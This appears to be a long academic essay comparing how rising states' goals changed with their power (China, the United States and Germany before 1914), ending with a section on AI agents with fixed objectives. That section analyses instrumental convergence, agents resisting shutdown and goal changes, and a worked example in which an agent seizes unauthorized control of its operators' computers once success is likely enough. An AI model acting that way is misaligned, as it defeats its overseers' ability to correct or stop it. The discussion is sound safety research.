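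It is often unclear whether officials have announced a new core interest. In April 2013 Japanese newspapers reported that a Chinese spokesperson had called the Senkakus a core interest. The USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on relations with China, compared the remark with earlier uses of the phrase and with China's careful statements afterwards, and doubted that the policy had changed. Zeng, Xiao and Breslin (2015) explain that if China will never compromise on its core interests, other governments badly need to know what they are, yet it remains unclear what is on the list. This vagueness can help Beijing, since rivals may hesitate over places that are not on the list.

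China's recent statements about the South China Sea are firm but not new. In September 2026 its foreign ministry again claimed "indisputable sovereignty" over the Spratly Islands and adjacent waters, Xinhua reported in *China firmly opposes any action of Philippines to harm China's sovereignty, rights* (2026). When the Philippines and Australia signed a defence agreement in November, a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson told countries from outside the region to stop meddling, according to Xinhua's *China urges non-regional countries to stop meddling in South China Sea issue* (2026). China also declared new baselines around Scarborough Shoal in November 2024, after the Philippines passed new maritime laws. Baselines are the lines from which a state measures its territorial waters, so drawing them made an old claim more precise without extending it to another reef.

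In its introduction to the article by Kang and colleagues, the newsletter Pekingnology asks whether China's growing capabilities have widened the set of issues over which it will use coercion, or only strengthened its enforcement within an old and limited set. For territory, the evidence mostly points to stronger enforcement of old claims, with eastern Bhutan as the clearest exception. The set has more room to grow outside territory, because China's official core interests also include economic development. As Ratner pointed out, this gives China more to protect as its companies spread abroad.

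## The United States and Germany as their power grew

Before 1914 no general rule against conquest restrained strong states, so their conduct shows more of what they wanted. The United States and Germany both became leading industrial powers in the decades before the First World War, and both pursued much more ambitious foreign policies in the 1890s. The main question in both cases is whether their governments had already wanted the same things in the 1860s and 1870s but could not get them.

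### American plans that failed

William Seward, the US Secretary of State from 1861 to 1869, wanted far more territory than he got. *Alaska And Its Problems* recounts that in 1861 he said Russia and Britain were building Arctic outposts on land that should be American, and that he expected the country's future capital to lie in the valley of Mexico. But in 1846 he had said that he would not give one human life for the rest of the continent, and he never abandoned that view.

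As the Civil War ended, Seward stopped worrying that new territory would spread slavery. American Heritage's *America's First Bid for Greenland* reports that he then pursued land more vigorously. In 1867 he bought Alaska from Russia and signed a treaty to buy two Caribbean islands, St Thomas and St John, from Denmark. According to *Dollars and Dominion*, a history of the negotiations, Denmark had been ready to sell for the right price since December 1865. The US Senate never ratified the treaty.

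Robert Walker, a former Treasury secretary who had pushed for the annexation of Texas, also wanted the United States to acquire Greenland and Iceland. In 1868 he gave Seward a report by Benjamin Peirce, a mining engineer, on the islands' resources (LSE, *Trump's Greenland plan is the rebirth of an 1867 American dream*, 2019). Canada was part of the attraction, because Peirce thought it would join the Union "peacefully and cheerfully" with Alaska on one side and Greenland on the other (quoted in Mathisen, *All-American Arctic*). Then a congressman from Wisconsin revealed the plan in a speech against paying for Alaska. Members laughed at the idea of buying glaciers, and the plan never reached negotiations, according to the Washington Examiner's *What happened the previous three times the US attempted to acquire Greenland*.

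Ulysses Grant, who became president in 1869, also failed when he tried to annex the Dominican Republic. In 1870 the Senate split 28 to 28 on his annexation treaty, far short of the two-thirds he needed. Seward's plans for a canal across Central America failed too. Colombia and the US Senate both rejected his treaty, according to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, which casts doubt on his reputation as a founder of American empire.

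American governments repeatedly returned to some of these plans. In 1896 the Republican Party's platform called for buying the Danish islands as a naval station. The Senate approved a purchase in 1902, but the upper house of the Danish parliament rejected it, and the United States bought the islands in 1917 for $25 million. Seward had wanted them for the same purpose fifty years earlier, when the country had much less use for a distant harbour. This is the clearest American example of a goal that came before the means.

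### What Zakaria's counts show

By the 1880s the United States had the means to do much more abroad than it did. Between 1873 and 1913 its economy grew by about 5% a year and Britain's by 1.6%, according to Zakaria's figures, cited in The Mises Review's *Foreign Policy as Pseudo-Science* (1998). At those rates, American output grew sevenfold in forty years, while Britain's nearly doubled. Yet around 1890 the American army ranked fourteenth in the world, behind Bulgaria's, and the navy was weaker than Italy's.

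Zakaria examined 54 opportunities the United States had to expand between 1865 and 1908, in places including Canada, the Dominican Republic and Iceland. He found that it took 6 of 22 (27%) before 1889 and 25 of 32 (78%) afterwards. He attributes the increase to greater state power, because by the 1890s presidents had a more professional civil service and more control over Congress.

These counts combine attempts that Congress blocked with opportunities that nobody in office wanted to take, so they do not show that American goals stayed the same. The number of opportunities may also depend on what a government wants, because a government that wants islands will look for them. Zakaria found 22 opportunities in the first 24 years and 32 in the next 19, nearly twice as many per year.

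In the first period, Zakaria scored 15 cases for his own theory and 2 for defensive realism, and found 5 unclear. David Gordon, who reviewed the book for The Mises Review, called the exercise worthless because Zakaria counts both expansion and restraint as support for his theory. That judgment is too harsh, because a theory that expects weak governments to hold back and strong ones to expand can claim both results, provided we can measure a government's strength without looking at whether it expanded. Zakaria has some independent evidence of strength, such as the growth of the civil service. But he also treats the presidents' defeats in the Senate as signs of weakness, and these are close to the outcome he wants to explain.

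In *Strong State, Weaker Theory*, the historian Robert Beisner disputes some of Zakaria's cases. He doubts Zakaria's claims that Seward's slow pressure on France to leave Mexico was an American retreat and that Washington backed down in its quarrel with Britain over Venezuela in 1895–96. He also objects that Zakaria uses territory as the ultimate measure of influence. A government can gain influence in many other ways, and a historian who counts mainly territory is bound to conclude that the United States became a power only in 1898.

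The growth of the federal government also can't explain the large gains of the 1840s. Under President James Polk, the United States acquired Texas, Oregon and California with a much weaker government than it had in the 1880s, a problem that a review of Zakaria for the Foundation for Economic Education raises. Someone who thinks goals are fixed can reply that expansion was easy because Mexico was weak. That is reasonable, but it explains the gains by how easy expansion was rather than by state power.

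Amr Sabet, in another review of Zakaria's book, suggests that money mattered more than Zakaria allows. The Civil War left an unprecedented national debt. Zakaria himself says that an economic depression reduced interest in Cuba and that Congress became more willing to spend once finances eased in the early 1880s. Sabet also thinks economic growth may have produced the stronger government. If so, national wealth and state power are harder to separate than Zakaria claims, but this would strengthen the new-means explanation because growth still came first.

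### Why the Senate refused

Zakaria sees the Senate mainly as an obstacle that kept presidents from using the country's resources. But the Senate is part of the state, so its votes are also evidence of what the state wanted. Whether the early failures support the view that the country's goals stayed fixed therefore depends on why senators voted no.

Charles Sumner, who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, led the opposition to annexing the Dominican Republic. He supported expansion elsewhere. He had spoken in favour of buying Alaska, and in 1869 he hoped that Britain would give up Canada to settle American claims from the Civil War. He opposed Grant's treaty largely because he thought it would endanger the independence of neighbouring Haiti, and a larger budget would not have changed his mind. Some of the conflict was personal. In Times Higher Education, Ryan describes an antagonism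 between Sumner and Seward as well as one between Congress and the executive.

Maass argues in *The Picky Eagle* (2020) that when American leaders declined to annex territory, it was mostly because they objected to the consequences. They assumed that any land they annexed would eventually become a state with its own votes in Congress. They worried that those votes would weaken their own influence, and most thought that neighbouring peoples were unfit to be American citizens. They therefore preferred thinly populated land such as Louisiana and California, and turned down southern Mexico, eastern Canada and much of the Caribbean, although these places had more people to tax and recruit. In *War on the Rocks*, Maass adds that they sometimes tried to acquire sparsely settled parts of western Canada but never seriously tried to annex the whole country.

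If Maass is right, the goals behind American annexation were limited and hardly changed. Maass bases this on 23 case studies from 1775 to 1898. Once American leaders rejected a territory, their successors rarely reconsidered, so the country gradually ran out of places it wanted. Annexation became rarer as American power grew, which is the opposite of what the income effect would predict if states always wanted more territory.

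The United States stayed interested in the places it declined to annex. By 1905, when the country was far stronger than it had been under Grant, its government wanted less Dominican land but more control over Dominican affairs. President Theodore Roosevelt had said in 1904 that he wanted to annex the Dominican Republic about as much as a gorged boa constrictor wants to swallow a porcupine wrong end first. The next year his officials took over collecting its customs duties, partly to keep European creditors away.

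The answer again depends on how the goal is defined. American ambition shrank if the goal was territory, but it may have grown or stayed the same if the goal was influence. In that case, the presidents Zakaria studies were simply finding easier ways to gain influence.

### New arguments in the 1890s

In *The Influence of Sea Power upon History* (1890), the American naval officer Alfred Thayer Mahan argued that great nations had grown rich and secure through overseas trade, and that they needed a battle fleet and distant bases to protect it. After a depression began in 1893, businessmen and politicians argued that American factories made more than Americans could buy, so the country needed markets in Asia and Latin America. These arguments spread just before the United States began to take colonies, which suggests that they may have changed its goals.

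Zakaria doubts that the economy was the main cause, because historians have used bad times to explain both the inactivity of the 1870s and the expansion of the 1890s. Sabet replies that the same condition can have opposite effects in different circumstances. A depression might lead a government with large debts to cut spending but lead one with growing export industries to look for customers abroad.

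Many of the arguments were not new either. Seward had spoken in the 1850s of the Pacific's importance to American trade. *Roundtable 12-5 on The Picky Eagle* (Goddard, Copeland and colleagues, 2021) quotes Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who in 1895 described the country's record of conquest and colonization as "unequalled by any people in the 19th century". Lodge thought he was continuing a tradition. Mahan gave people who already wanted harbours and a canal a better case for them, but he may also have persuaded people who had not wanted them before.

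American policy on Hawaii changed quickly in the 1890s. President Benjamin Harrison proposed annexing the islands in 1893, after American settlers helped overthrow their queen. His successor, Grover Cleveland, deeply opposed annexation. William McKinley then tried and failed to annex the islands in 1897, and succeeded in 1898, according to the National Constitution Center's *A brief history of the annexation of foreign territories*. The country's power changed little in those five years, so Cleveland and the other two presidents must have disagreed because they wanted different things.

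The change between 1897 and 1898 had other causes. In the roundtable that Goddard and colleagues published, the political scientist Dale Copeland points out that racial objections had defeated annexation up to 1897 and were still strong in 1898, when Hawaii had about 103,000 nonwhite inhabitants and 6,700 white ones. He thinks fear that Japan would take the islands made the difference, along with competition for Asian markets. The war with Spain had also made Hawaii useful as a stop on the way to the Philippines, so senators who cared about security had new reasons to want it. McKinley used a joint resolution, which needs only a simple majority, but the easier procedure did not decide the outcome, because the Senate passed the resolution by 42 votes to 21, the two-thirds that a treaty would have required.

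Copeland also uses the case to criticize Maass. Maass can explain why Congress accepted Hawaii in 1898 by saying that the domestic costs were no longer too high, but if Congress had rejected it again, he could have said that they still were. The Alaska decision raises the same problem because it could also have gone either way.

The Philippines are a better example of a new goal. No American government before 1898 had tried to acquire them. Naval planners had considered attacking Manila in 1896, but mainly to put pressure on Spain in a war over Cuba. After the navy destroyed the Spanish squadron there, McKinley decided to keep the islands. Beisner writes that McKinley put two opponents of empire on the five-man peace commission to look modest, knowing that the other members could outvote them. The Senate narrowly approved the treaty after fighting broke out between American and Filipino troops.

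This new goal did not last. By 1907 Roosevelt considered the Philippines the weak point of American policy in East Asia, and the country took few further colonies. Growing capacity can explain how the United States could capture the islands, but not why its leaders began to want colonies and then stopped while the country kept growing stronger.

Beisner thinks Zakaria generally gives ideas too little weight. In his view, saying that McKinley expanded because he discovered he could is no better than explaining the Vietnam War by the number of soldiers and transport planes Kennedy and Johnson had. He also points to the sharp differences between Herbert Hoover and Franklin Roosevelt, and between Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan. Hoover's suspicion of strong central government was ideological, so the weakness of the American state may sometimes reflect what its leaders wanted.

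### How strength widened American fears after 1945

Rose reports that Zakaria found the United States usually reduced its commitments when it faced a real threat and expanded when it felt more secure. Zakaria took this as evidence against defensive realism. In *Realism and America's Rise*, Lynn-Jones (1998) was persuaded that American leaders sought a larger role when they saw their country's power increase, but he found Zakaria's critique of defensive realism more stimulating than convincing.

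According to Rose's summary, Leffler found that growing American capabilities helped drive the Truman administration's sense of threat. This shows why it is difficult to separate new goals from new means. A weak country has little reason to worry about who governs Greece, because it can't do anything about it. A country that can send money and advisers has to decide whether to do so, and its officials start to worry about what might happen in ten years if they don't.

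This is consistent with fixed goals, since American officials may have wanted only security in both 1886 and 1946. But the list of things they thought security required grew with their power, and the argument implies no limit to that list.

By 1946, the threats to the United States had changed along with its strength. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor had shown that an ocean gave less protection than Americans had thought, the atomic bomb made a surprise attack far more dangerous, and the Soviet army occupied half of Europe. Technology alone could change an American interest, as it did in Greenland. In 1916, as part of the deal to buy the Danish Caribbean islands, the United States said it would not object to Danish control of all of Greenland. Thirty years later it offered $100 million for the island, because long-range bombers could now cross the Arctic.

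### Bismarck's restraint

Germany showed more restraint just after its greatest victories than a generation later. Prussia fought three wars between 1864 and 1871, united most of the German states under its king, and took Alsace and part of Lorraine from France. Otto von Bismarck, the new empire's chancellor, then called Germany "satiated" and sought no more land in Europe during his remaining 19 years in office.

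Bismarck's private papers match what he said in public. In a memorandum of 1877, he wrote that he wanted no new territory for Germany. He wanted every power except France to need Germany, and the powers' relations with one another to keep them from combining against it. When German generals urged a preventive war against Russia in 1887, he refused.

Bismarck may still have held back because expansion was too dangerous. In 1875, after German newspapers hinted at another war with France, Britain and Russia warned Berlin against one. Bismarck may have learned from this that any further gain would unite Europe against him, and in the 1877 memorandum he admitted to a nightmare of hostile coalitions. Gilpin would classify Germany in this position as deterred, and Fiammenghi's curve predicts that it would show restraint even if it cared only about survival.

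But Bismarck also showed little interest in land that nationalists considered German, such as the German-speaking parts of Austria. He thought Austria-Hungary was more useful as an ally, and he did not want millions more Catholics in the state when his government was already struggling against a Catholic party. These reasons for refusing land resemble the ones Maass found in the United States. They suggest that Bismarck's aims were limited and that fear of a coalition gave him another reason to stop.

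His one burst of expansion came overseas in 1884 and 1885, when Germany claimed territories in Africa and the Pacific that were together several times its own size. The claims carried little risk because Britain was busy with disputes elsewhere, and Bismarck expected private companies to pay for running the colonies. When the companies failed to do so, he lost interest. His government was willing to take colonies, but did not want them enough to spend heavily or face serious opposition. In 1888 he told an explorer that his map of Africa lay in Europe, with Russia on one side, France on the other and Germany in the middle.

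### World power and the battle fleet

Wilhelm II became emperor in 1888 and forced Bismarck to resign in 1890. Over the next few years, prominent Germans began to describe the unification Bismarck had achieved as a beginning. The sociologist Max Weber said in 1895 that unification would have been a costly youthful prank if it was meant to be the end of German ambitions rather than the start of a bid for world power. In 1896 Wilhelm announced that the German Empire had become a world empire.

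Germany made the pursuit of world power its policy in 1897, when Wilhelm appointed Bernhard von Bülow to run the foreign ministry and Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz to run the navy office. Germany seized the Chinese port of Jiaozhou that November. In December Bülow told parliament that Germany did not want to put anyone else in the shade but demanded its own place in the sun. The policy, called Weltpolitik or "world policy", aimed at colonies, markets and a say in distant disputes. A navy law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships, and a second law in 1900 doubled the number to 38.

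Tirpitz planned the fleet mainly with Britain in mind. He reasoned that even a fleet too small to defeat the British navy could do enough damage to leave Britain exposed to France and Russia, so Britain would make concessions to Germany rather than risk a battle. The plan failed because Britain built more ships and settled its disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907.

### Whether growth explains the German fleet

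Germany could not have afforded Tirpitz's fleet in 1871. Its population grew from about 41 million that year to more than 65 million by 1913, and its steel industry overtook Britain's in the 1890s. But some Germans had wanted a fleet long before there was a German state to pay for one. The liberal assembly in Frankfurt that tried to unite Germany founded a navy in 1848, and the German governments that inherited it sold most of the ships at auction in 1852.

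However, the people who had this wish did not run Bismarck's government, and growth did not suddenly accelerate in 1897. Leo von Caprivi, chancellor from 1890 to 1894, governed a country nearly as rich as Bülow's, but he concentrated on Europe and gave up claims in East Africa in exchange for Heligoland, a small North Sea island. The demand for world power came mostly from outside his cabinet.

The budget also suggests a change in priorities. German spending on the navy rose from less than a fifth of spending on the army in 1898 to more than half in 1911. A richer Germany with the same priorities could have bought more ships, but it would normally have bought more soldiers too, since its most dangerous neighbours, France and Russia, threatened it by land. Castillo and colleagues found that the military's total share of German output did not rise dramatically before 1913, so a shift within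 the military budget paid for part of the fleet.

### Whether Germany wanted recognition

Murray argues that Germany wanted other states to recognize it as a world power, and that the fleet was a symbol of that status. This helps explain why Germany built battleships designed for the North Sea, when long-range cruisers would have better protected its distant colonies and trade. But Tirpitz also needed battleships in the North Sea to put pressure on Britain, so the choice of ship fits his strategy equally well.

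British rejection cannot have caused Germany's original naval plan, because British ministers discussed an alliance with Germany several times between 1898 and 1901, while the German parliament was passing the navy laws. Rejection may have made German leaders more stubborn later. This order of events is a problem for the version of the argument in which rejection came first, but not for Murray's claim that Germany aspired to a new status before anyone refused it.

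The German case is also better evidence of a new wish for status than the Chinese case. China was weak when it lost the status it now seems to want back. Germany was already the strongest state on the continent under Bismarck, but he compared it with its European neighbours and did not think it had to match Britain's position overseas to be respected. Bülow and Wilhelm thought it did, and compared it with the British Empire instead.

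Murray says the United States acquired seven times as much territory as Germany between 1898 and 1913, yet Britain accommodated the Americans. That ratio seems to leave out the part of the French Congo that Germany gained in 1911, which was almost as big as the Philippines. Her point still holds, because American gains were at least as large as Germany's. By 1903 Britain had accepted an American canal in Central America and sided with the United States over Alaska's border with Canada.

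This difference in treatment is weak evidence of whose aims were larger. The German fleet was a day's sail from the British coast, while the American fleet was across the Atlantic, so Britain had more to fear from German ships even if both governments wanted the same things. British acceptance may still have affected American aims. A government that gets its canal through negotiation has no reason to adopt the goal of breaking British power, and Americans never had to decide how to respond to a British refusal.

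### Whether new leaders and coalitions explain it

German policy changed more in step with the country's leaders than with any measure of its growth. Wilhelm came to the throne at 29 because his father, who had more liberal views, died of cancer after 99 days as emperor. Wilhelm loved ships, and said in 1894 that he was devouring Mahan's book and trying to learn it by heart. Germany's growth did not cause his accession, and if his father had reigned longer, the country might have had a different foreign policy with the same industry.

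Kaiser Wilhelm II needed parliament to approve the money for a fleet. In March 1897 it cut the navy's request sharply, and the head of the navy office resigned. A year later, the same parliament passed Tirpitz's first navy law, though Germany was hardly richer. As with Hawaii, the votes changed much faster than the country's power. Tirpitz had offered a fixed building programme in place of yearly requests, met with members individually, and organized a campaign of lectures and pamphlets.

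Historians have often explained these votes as a bargain of the kind Snyder describes, in which industrialists got warships and landowners got tariffs on imported grain. Steelmakers profited, and the Krupp company helped to finance the Navy League, which campaigned for a larger fleet. But the explanation fits other facts less well. Many landowners disliked the cost of the navy, the government depended on votes from the Catholic Centre Party, and the tariff law came only in 1902.

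Growth probably affected the voters more than the emperor. It enlarged the middle class of merchants, engineers and teachers who joined patriotic associations, and many of them wanted their country to have more influence in the world. To that extent, Germany's rise may have helped change its goals. But these groups had forerunners in 1848, and without a sympathetic emperor and a skilled admiral they might have remained a noisy minority.

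### The two cases on the five tests

The table scores both countries on the five tests set out earlier.

| Test | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes from before the means existed | Fixed goals for the Danish islands and a canal; new goal for the Philippines | Liberals wanted a fleet in 1848; Bismarck's government did not seek world power |
| Retreat when power falls | Too little decline to judge | Too little decline to judge |
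| Sudden shifts in power | Mixed: a quick new claim to the Philippines | Mostly new means in 1905; disputed in 1914 |
| Stopping with power to spare | Limited aims for territory, not for influence | Limited aims under Bismarck, larger aims from 1897 |
| Equal strength, different conduct | Goals changed with the president | Goals changed with the emperor and his ministers |

The United States came closest to decline just after the Civil War, when its army shrank from about a million men to fewer than 60,000 within two years. Seward's plans grew more ambitious in those years. This is weak evidence that a state's goals do not depend on its strength, because he hoped to buy territory, which did not require soldiers. In Germany, the navy lost ground to Britain's after 1909, and the government turned back to the army in 1912 and 1913. Tirpitz's hopes had been disappointed and Russia was rearming,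 so either changed goals or changed means could explain the retreat.

In March 1905 Japan defeated the main Russian army in Manchuria, which left France without an effective ally and suddenly shifted the balance of power in Germany's favour. Three weeks later Wilhelm landed at Tangier and challenged French plans to control Morocco. Bülow had been in office for years, so new means are a likelier explanation for the timing than new goals. Germany demanded a conference rather than attacking France, though its chance of winning a war was better than at any time since 1871. That is hard to reconcile with the view that its government was already determined to dominate Europe by force.

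By September 1914 German demands had become far larger. With the army close to Paris, the chancellor's office drafted a memorandum of war aims that would have made Belgium a dependent state, weakened France permanently, and created a large German colony across central Africa. The historian Fritz Fischer argued that these aims predated the war, which would mean Germany had been waiting for the means to pursue them. His critics replied that officials wrote them in a few weeks, when victory seemed near, which would suggest that the prospect of victory enlarged Germany's goals. The memorandum's date alone cannot settle this, and historians still disagree about how to read the prewar documents.

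The American record supports fixed goals more than the German one does, but only for harbours, canals and influence near home. The annexation of the Philippines does not fit, and the fact that the United States stopped annexing territory shows that even a lasting wish for it could have limits. Germany's record gives more support to changed goals, because a strong government that had been content gave way to one that wanted more. In both countries, the clearest changes in goals came when new people took office. Growth gave them the means to carry out their plans, but it did not determine who took office.

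## AI systems whose objectives do not change

Historians can seldom be sure that a state's goals stayed the same as it grew, because its voters and leaders changed too. With an AI system, we can assume that the objective stays fixed and ask how greater capability alone would affect its behavior. This section considers agents, which are AI systems that choose actions to achieve an objective. An agent's means include its skills, computing power, money and access to other systems. Saying that an agent "prefers" a plan means only that it would choose that plan over the alternatives.

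The classic arguments about power-seeking AI start with the simpler case of a system whose objective is fixed. A real system may pursue a different objective from the one its developers trained it to pursue, and further training may change that objective.

### Goals that help with almost any objective

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and prevent changes to their goals "unless explicitly counteracted". He called these tendencies drives. His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reasoned that the robot can't play chess while it is off, so it should try to stop people from turning it off. It would also benefit from more computing power, and from money for chess books and tutors (*Rational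 Agents Have Universal Drives*, 2013). It might copy itself and spread the copies out, so that losing one would matter less. The robot would pursue survival and money without being given either as a goal, because both help it play chess.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, used the term instrumental convergence for the idea that some intermediate goals help to achieve many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The five he listed are staying in operation, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He also defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. For example, a highly intelligent system might care only about calculating digits of pi. If the thesis is right, we can't tell from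 an agent's intelligence whether its goals are good, but instrumental convergence may still allow us to predict some of what it will do.

Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file tax returns to avoid trouble and feel no urge to do it. An instrumental goal is like a harbour that a state values only for refuelling, and the agent should drop the goal once it stops being useful.

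The neoclassical realists Rose describes make a similar claim about states and influence, but their claim depends on international anarchy. Bostrom's argument applies to any agent that plans ahead and has an objective concerning the future, even one under close human supervision. Supervision makes acting on these reasons less worthwhile for the agent but does not remove them.

Bostrom, like Gilpin, weighs the gains from expansion against the effort and resources it takes. An agent that can't easily acquire resources or put them to use may find that expansion isn't worth the effort. The same may hold for an agent that competes with others of similar power. But Bostrom thinks an agent with advanced technology and no serious rivals would keep expanding even if each gain were small. If it cared only about its home planet, for example, it could still use resources from elsewhere to defend that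 planet.

Limited aims may restrain an AI agent less than they seem to restrain states with territorial claims. Bostrom's example is an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Suppose it has made them, with a 1% chance of a mistake, and each check cuts that chance to a tenth of what it was. The first check raises its chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. If the agent treats each check as being as bad as a 0.05-point drop in its chance of success, it stops after two. If checking has no downside for the agent, it never stops, and it may keep acquiring resources for more checks.

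An agent's incentive to preserve its final goals also gives some support to the assumption that its objective stays fixed. An agent that wants more paperclips will expect fewer of them if someone changes what it wants, so it has a reason to resist the change. Bostrom allows for exceptions. For example, an agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it.

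### When taking control becomes the better plan

Suppose an AI agent's only objective is to complete a task. If it stays within its permissions, it completes the task with probability 0.9. It could instead try to take unauthorized control of its operators' computers, which would succeed with probability q. With control, it would complete the task with probability 0.99, because nobody could interrupt it or refuse it resources. If the attempt failed, the operators would shut it down and it would never complete the task.

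Trying to take control therefore gives the agent a 0.99q chance of completing the task, which is better than 0.9 when q is greater than about 0.91. The last column of the table shows a second agent, whose objective also counts taking control as a loss of 0.1.

| Chance that taking control succeeds (q) | Value of permitted means | Value of taking control | Value of taking control, with a loss of 0.1 |
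|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.900 | 0.495 | 0.395 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.791 |
| 0.96 | 0.900 | 0.950 | 0.850 |
| 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.890 |

The first agent stays within its permissions in the top two rows and takes control in the bottom two, although its objective is the same throughout. Its behaviour changes abruptly when q passes 0.91, whereas the growing state in the earlier example spent a little more abroad with each increase in its resources. Bostrom describes the same kind of switch in an agent that calculates digits of pi. The agent may cooperate with people for as long as this produces the most digits, but if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

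The second agent never takes control, because doing so would be worth only 0.89 to it even if success were certain. Greater capability changes the first agent's conduct but not the second's, so we need to know both what an agent can do and what its objective contains.

The loss has to be larger than what the agent gains from control, which is at most 0.09 here. On a harder task, where permitted means succeed only half the time, control could add as much as 0.49. The second agent would then take control once q exceeded about 0.61. An aversion strong enough for routine work may therefore fail on a difficult task.

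Greater capability can also make taking control less attractive. If the agent became so good at its job that permitted means succeeded with probability 0.99, control would add nothing, and even the first agent would have no reason to seize it. Similarly, the poor country stops raiding for grain once it can buy it. Whether an agent becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable depends partly on which grows faster, its ability to take control or its ability to do its job without control.

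### Counting the objectives that favour survival

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed these ideas mathematically. They used Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions, and a reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects the most reward possible. Because designers might give a future system any of countless reward functions, Turner and colleagues asked what optimal policies would do for most of them.

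Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the method with a simplified version of Pac-Man. The game can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he reaches a cherry, or he reaches an apple. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Death has the highest reward in two of them and a fruit has the highest in the other four, so Pac-Man does best by staying alive under most of the assignments. If there were one way to die and 99 ways to survive, all with different rewards, he would do best by surviving under 99% of the assignments.

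Turner and colleagues defined an agent's power in a given situation as how well it could do from there, on average, across many possible reward functions. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Agents that maximize their average reward over the long run also tend to avoid shutdown, because shutdown leaves them no further options. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. Their theorems covered only optimal agents in finite environments.

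Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that the system chooses optimally. They called a decision-making process retargetable if changing one of its settings, such as the reward function, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. Suppose each setting that leads to shutdown can be matched with three different settings that lead elsewhere, and no two shutdown settings share a match. Then at least three-quarters of the settings lead elsewhere, whether or not the process chooses optimally.

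They applied this to the video game Montezuma's Revenge. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never found its way out of the first room, so no choice of rewards could make it go anywhere else. A better algorithm that can explore the next three rooms may find a sword there, as well as the key in the first room. It will stay for the key or leave for the sword, depending on which has the higher reward. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable and more likely to produce agents that seek power.

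They also argued that the agents of 2022 were safe because they could not learn the complicated series of actions needed to resist their designers, even though most reward functions would have favoured resistance. In the terms of the worked example, q was close to zero. This is the new-means explanation applied to AI, and it implies that the good behaviour of weak systems is a poor guide to how strong ones will behave.

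Turner later criticized how he had first presented these ideas. In a 2023 note on an early blog post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it gave a very unrealistic picture of rewards, which shape a system during training but need not become its goal. He added that his work with Tadepalli treats reward functions more realistically.

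### What we can predict without knowing an agent's goal

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney seeks a more general result. He considers an agent that chooses between positions, each of which lets it bring about certain outcomes with certain probabilities. The agent maximizes expected value, but we know almost nothing about which outcomes it values. Tarsney models this ignorance by drawing the agent's goals at random, without favouring any outcome over another.

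An agent with a randomly chosen goal is more likely to choose one position over another if the first lets it do everything the second does and more. Survival is an example, since an agent that survives can still choose to do nothing. The agent is almost certain to choose a position that improves its chances of achieving any goal it might have. Extra money or computing power might do this.

Another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, had objected to a similar claim by arguing that if we define power as the ability to achieve one's ends at no cost, it is trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney accepts that his first results are elementary, but replies that they also have implications for risk, because an agent that values a more powerful position more highly will accept some risk to reach it. In the worked example, the first agent will accept up to about a 9% risk of failure.

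In practice, most choices open some possibilities and close others, so it is often unclear which position gives an agent more power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what a random agent will choose. A version of his proof shows why by comparing two positions with the same four possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to one-half, leaving each of the others at one-sixth.

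An agent that likes three of the outcomes and dislikes the fourth should choose the first position, where it can guarantee an outcome it likes. In the second position, its chance would be only five-sixths. But an agent that likes just one outcome should choose the second position, where its chance of getting that outcome is one-half instead of one-third. Neither position is more powerful for both agents, so we need to know something about an agent's goals to predict its choice.

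This problem largely disappears if an agent can get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could serve its goals better, whatever they are. Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Instrumental convergence should therefore predict most about agents with a good chance of near-total control. If future agents have many strong rivals, seeking power will be risky and the theory will predict much less. Fiammenghi's argument about states is similar, because a state that gets past the dangerous middle range of power no longer needs to fear a coalition.

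Even then, an agent that seeks power doesn't have to take it from anyone else. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any toppings another suggested, so each has complete power over the order. But when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, one agent's power to get its way depends at least partly on the others being unable to stop it.

### From useful power to catastrophe

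Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that defenders of instrumental convergence often conflate three claims of increasing strength. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue power. The third is that they will seek so much power that, if they succeed, humanity will permanently lose control of its future. Most of the arguments support only the first claim, but warnings of catastrophe depend on the third.

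Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He resembles the second agent in the table, for which even certain success isn't worth the loss. Instrumental convergence explains why control raises the chance of completing the task from 0.9 to 0.99, but it doesn't establish whether the agent's objective also counts taking control as a loss, or how large that loss is.

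His first objection to Turner and colleagues is that avoiding shutdown is different from trying to disempower humanity. An agent might keep its options open in order to save whales. Avoiding shutdown would make a hostile agent harder to stop, but someone still has to show that the agent would be hostile. This criticism is fair, since Turner and colleagues left the step from avoiding shutdown to taking resources from others as a conjecture.

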